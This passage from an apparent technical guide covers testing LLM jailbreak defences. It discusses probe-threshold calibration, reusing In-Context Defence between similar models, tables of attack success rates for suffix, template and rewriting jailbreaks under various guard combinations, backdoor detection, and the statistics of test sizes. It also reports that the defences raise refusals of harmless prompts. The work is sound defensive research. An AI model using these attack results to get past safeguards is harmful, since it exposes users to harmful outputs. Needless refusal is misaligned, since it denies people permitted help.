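Developers often choose a threshold by deciding what share of harmless prompts they are willing to block. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of their probes to block 1% of 805 general instructions, then tried them on other harmless prompts. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 26% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The early-layer probe blocked 7% of the JailbreakBench requests and 1% of the OR-Bench sample.

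The 26% probably overstates how often the probe would block harmless requests in ordinary traffic, since JailbreakBench pairs its harmless requests with harmful ones on similar subjects. Vicuna would have refused 8 of the 26 blocked requests anyway, so the probe added 18 refusals per 100 harmless requests, still far above the intended 1%.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-block rate on new harmless traffic. The paper warns that curated instructions can differ substantially from what people send to real chatbots.

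A threshold can also transfer worse for one model than for another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity guardrail that checked replies from two models, Luna and Sol. The calibration rule flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either model. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 from Luna and 69 of 192 from Sol. The stricter threshold also reduced detection of real problems in Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

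A detector that transfers poorly may still work with a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Its readings averaged 0.68 on summarisation and 0.83 on maths problems when no trigger was present, and far below both when one was. The paper recommends resetting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector.

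### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

Developers who can't afford to optimise a defence for every model might reuse one from a model that behaves similarly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* gives a way to measure this similarity. The researchers sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and used a separate embedding model to turn each response into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The distance between models A and B is

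distance = √[(1/m) · Σ ‖Aⱼ − Bⱼ‖²], summed over j = 1 to m

Here m is the number of prompts, and Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two models' average response vectors for prompt j. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works for models whose weights are secret.

The researchers used In-Context Defence with a single refused attack as the example. For each of 23 development models, they tested 220 candidate examples against 99 attacks and kept the one that gave the lowest attack success rate. They then gave other models the example chosen for their nearest neighbour among the 23.

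On the 30 models that had a development model from the same provider, the nearest neighbour's example lowered the ASR by 32.7 points and an example from the same provider lowered it by 28.6, as measured by a keyword judge. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the nearest neighbour's advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9.

Choosing a good example seems to matter more than matching the example to the model. On the 15 models tested with every development model's example, giving each model its nearest neighbour's example lowered the ASR by 27.6 points under the keyword judge, while giving them all the best single example lowered it by 28.2. Under the language model judge, both approaches lowered it by 15.0 points. The comparison somewhat favours the single example, because the researchers picked it using its results on the same 15 models.

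The main weakness of this defence is that it makes models refuse more harmless prompts from ordinary users. When the development models received their own best examples, the share of 100 harmless prompts that they answered fell from 73% to 41% under the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% under the other judge. On new attacks, ASR fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose, so the example mostly made the models refuse more of everything. With one attack per 1,000 prompts and the costs used above, an equal change in both rates would mean that the lost answers outweighed the prevented harm by about 50 to 1.

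The distances may be more useful for estimating a new model's vulnerability. The best method combined the new model's position among the others with its results on only five prompts, and predicted its ASR with an average error of about 11 percentage points under the keyword judge. That is accurate enough for a first guess at whether the model's ASR is closer to 20% or 60%, but it doesn't show how compliance varies with the guardrail's score.

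### Choosing a combination

Luo and Han developed a procedure for choosing a combination of defences. They measured how much each defence lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, and kept those that lowered it least at each of three stages: filtering the prompt, changing the prompt and checking the response. They then tested the remaining defences on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 with five representative attacks, and combined the best ones across stages.

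The next table gives the ASR, in percent, for three of the attacks. The first adds an optimised suffix to the request, the second combines a suffix with a fixed template, and the third uses a language model to rewrite the request. The first two had 15 tries per request and the third had 80.

| Defence | Suffix, Vicuna | Suffix, GPT-3.5 | Template, Vicuna | Template, GPT-3.5 | Rewritten, Vicuna | Rewritten, GPT-3.5 |
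|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 95 |
| Self-Reminder | 59 | 3 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| In-Context Defence | 68 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| In-Context Defence, then Self-Reminder | 39 | 0 | 100 | 22 | 90 | 80 |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on the prompt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 57 |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on the response | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 9 |

The two models had nearly the same baselines, so baselines can't explain why Self-Reminder almost eliminated the suffix attack on GPT-3.5, while the attack still succeeded 59% of the time on Vicuna. Part of the gap may come from the attack, because Luo and Han optimised some of the suffixes on Vicuna. The order of the defences also mattered on GPT-3.5, where the template attack succeeded 78% of the time with Self-Reminder before In-Context Defence and 22% with the order reversed. On Vicuna it succeeded 99% or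 100% of the time in either order. The pairs of guard models gave much more similar results on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities. The "reduction" column shows the average relative reduction across the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. "Quality" is the change in a score for ordinary answers from three other models.

| Priority | Prompt filters | Prompt change | Response checks | Reduction | Quality | Parameters | Added delay |
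|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | PromptGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43 billion | 2.2 s |
| Utility | PromptGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35 billion | 0.5 s |
| Memory | PromptGuard, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7 billion | None |

The three combinations produced average reductions of 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested with 200 different harmful requests. This is good evidence that the combinations work beyond the two old models used to select them.

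On GPT-5.4-mini, the utility and memory combinations had similar averages, 92.3% and 90.4%, but the rewriting attack succeeded on none of the requests with the utility combination and on 21.5% with the memory combination. The average weights every attack equally, including a suffix attack that succeeded on only 4 of the 200 requests without a defence. One remaining success for that attack lowered the utility combination's average by 5 points. A developer choosing between combinations should therefore compare the residual ASR for the most successful attack.

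The memory combination also protected the two newer models less evenly. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 52% to 21.5% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 92% to 57% on Gemini. But the combination blocked only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 7% to 8% for the larger combinations.

Luo and Han tested the complete combinations, which is necessary because separate results can be misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured an ASR of 57% on Vicuna with their six weaker guardrails combined, but a prediction based on the attacks that succeeded against each guardrail separately would have been 47%. With all seven guardrails combined, 83% of harmless requests were refused, compared with the 60% they would have predicted from the separate results.

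None of Luo and Han's attacks adapted to the guard models, so the reductions they found may be smaller against an attacker who knows which guard model is in use.

### Running the test

The developer should first record the exact model version, system prompt, chat template, tokeniser, sampling settings, guardrail version and threshold. Any of these can affect the test results, so later tests are hard to interpret without this record.

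The next step is to send the same attack prompts to the model with and without the guardrail. For a filter that only blocks, one set of responses is enough for both conditions. Other defences need new responses, so the developer should also run the undefended model at least twice to see how much its results vary between identical runs. Results can vary even with random sampling turned off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 identical prompts this way, 6.3% of the responses changed.

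People should then label a sample of responses from every condition without knowing the condition, because the judge's accuracy may differ between conditions. The judge Luo and Han chose agreed with human labels on 82% of responses from undefended models and 90% from defended ones, in samples that deliberately included doubtful cases.

Harmless prompts should come from the deployment itself and cover all its users' languages and kinds of task. The developer can set the threshold on earlier prompts and check it on later ones. If the guardrail blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for its false-block rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With only 100 prompts, the developer would struggle to tell a 1% rate from a 5% rate.

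The adaptive tests should include at least two kinds of attacker, because the guardrail that does best against one can do badly against another. Each attacker should search for prompts that defeat the complete system, with every guardrail on, and should search for just as long against the undefended model. Running the final prompts from both searches with and without the guardrails then separates the guardrails' effect from the effect of finding better prompts.

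The developer should repeat the test after any change to the model, system prompt or tokeniser. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, one small Gemma model's attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 system prompts. A new tokeniser or chat template can change perplexity scores and let attackers forge control tokens.

If only the target model changes, a prompt-only filter's decisions on the recorded prompts still hold, so the developer needs only the new model's responses. A probe, however, needs a full retest. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false-block rate or cuts it by at least half. A developer could reset the threshold when the rate reaches either limit, though a steady false-block rate doesn't guarantee that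 the probe still detects attacks.

### How many prompts the test needs

To find out whether a guardrail helps one model more than another, the developer has to estimate the model-defence interaction from four attack success rates: each model's rate with and without the guardrail. Suppose each of these four cells uses n separate prompts. Sampling error is largest when every rate is 50%, where each has a variance of 0.25/n. The four variances add up to 1/n, so

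standard error = 1/√n

For an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. For an interaction of 20 percentage points,

n = (2.8 / 0.20)² = 196

The developer therefore needs about 196 prompts per cell, or 784 responses in all. Detecting an interaction half as large, 10 points, would require four times as many prompts, or 784 per cell. With 20 prompts per cell, the test could reliably detect only interactions of about 63 points or more.

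An imperfect judge increases the number of prompts needed. If it catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a true interaction of 20 points will measure as 14 points on average, and the test will need about 400 prompts per cell.

Using the same prompts in all four cells can reduce the number considerably. For each prompt, let d be the guardrail's effect on model A minus its effect on model B, where an effect is 1 if the guardrail stops a successful attack, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if it causes a new success. The interaction is the average of d, and the required number of prompts is

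n ≈ 196 × variance of d

The variance is 1 in the worst case with independent outcomes. Running the same prompts with and without the guardrail usually lowers it, because a prompt that succeeds without the guardrail is more likely to succeed with it. If the correlation between those two outcomes is 0.5 on both models, and the guardrail's effects on the two models are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.5 and 98 prompts are enough.

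The saving can be larger for a filter that only blocks, since its effect on a prompt is always 0 or 1. Suppose it lowers the ASR by 30 points on one model and 10 on the other. The effects have variances of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the effects are unrelated, the variance of d is 0.30 and the test needs about 59 prompts. The test needs fewer prompts if the filter tends to stop the same attacks on both models, and more if it tends to stop different ones. A small pilot can estimate the variance before the main test.

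Running each prompt several times reduces the noise from random sampling of responses, but it isn't a substitute for testing more varied prompts. Running 20 prompts ten times each gives 200 responses per cell, but the result still depends on whether those 20 prompts are typical of the attacks the system will face.

Showing that harmful answers are very rare takes far more tests than comparing two models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the number needed, assuming that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The evaluator needs at least 915 tests with no failure for a harm rate of 1%, and at least 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%.
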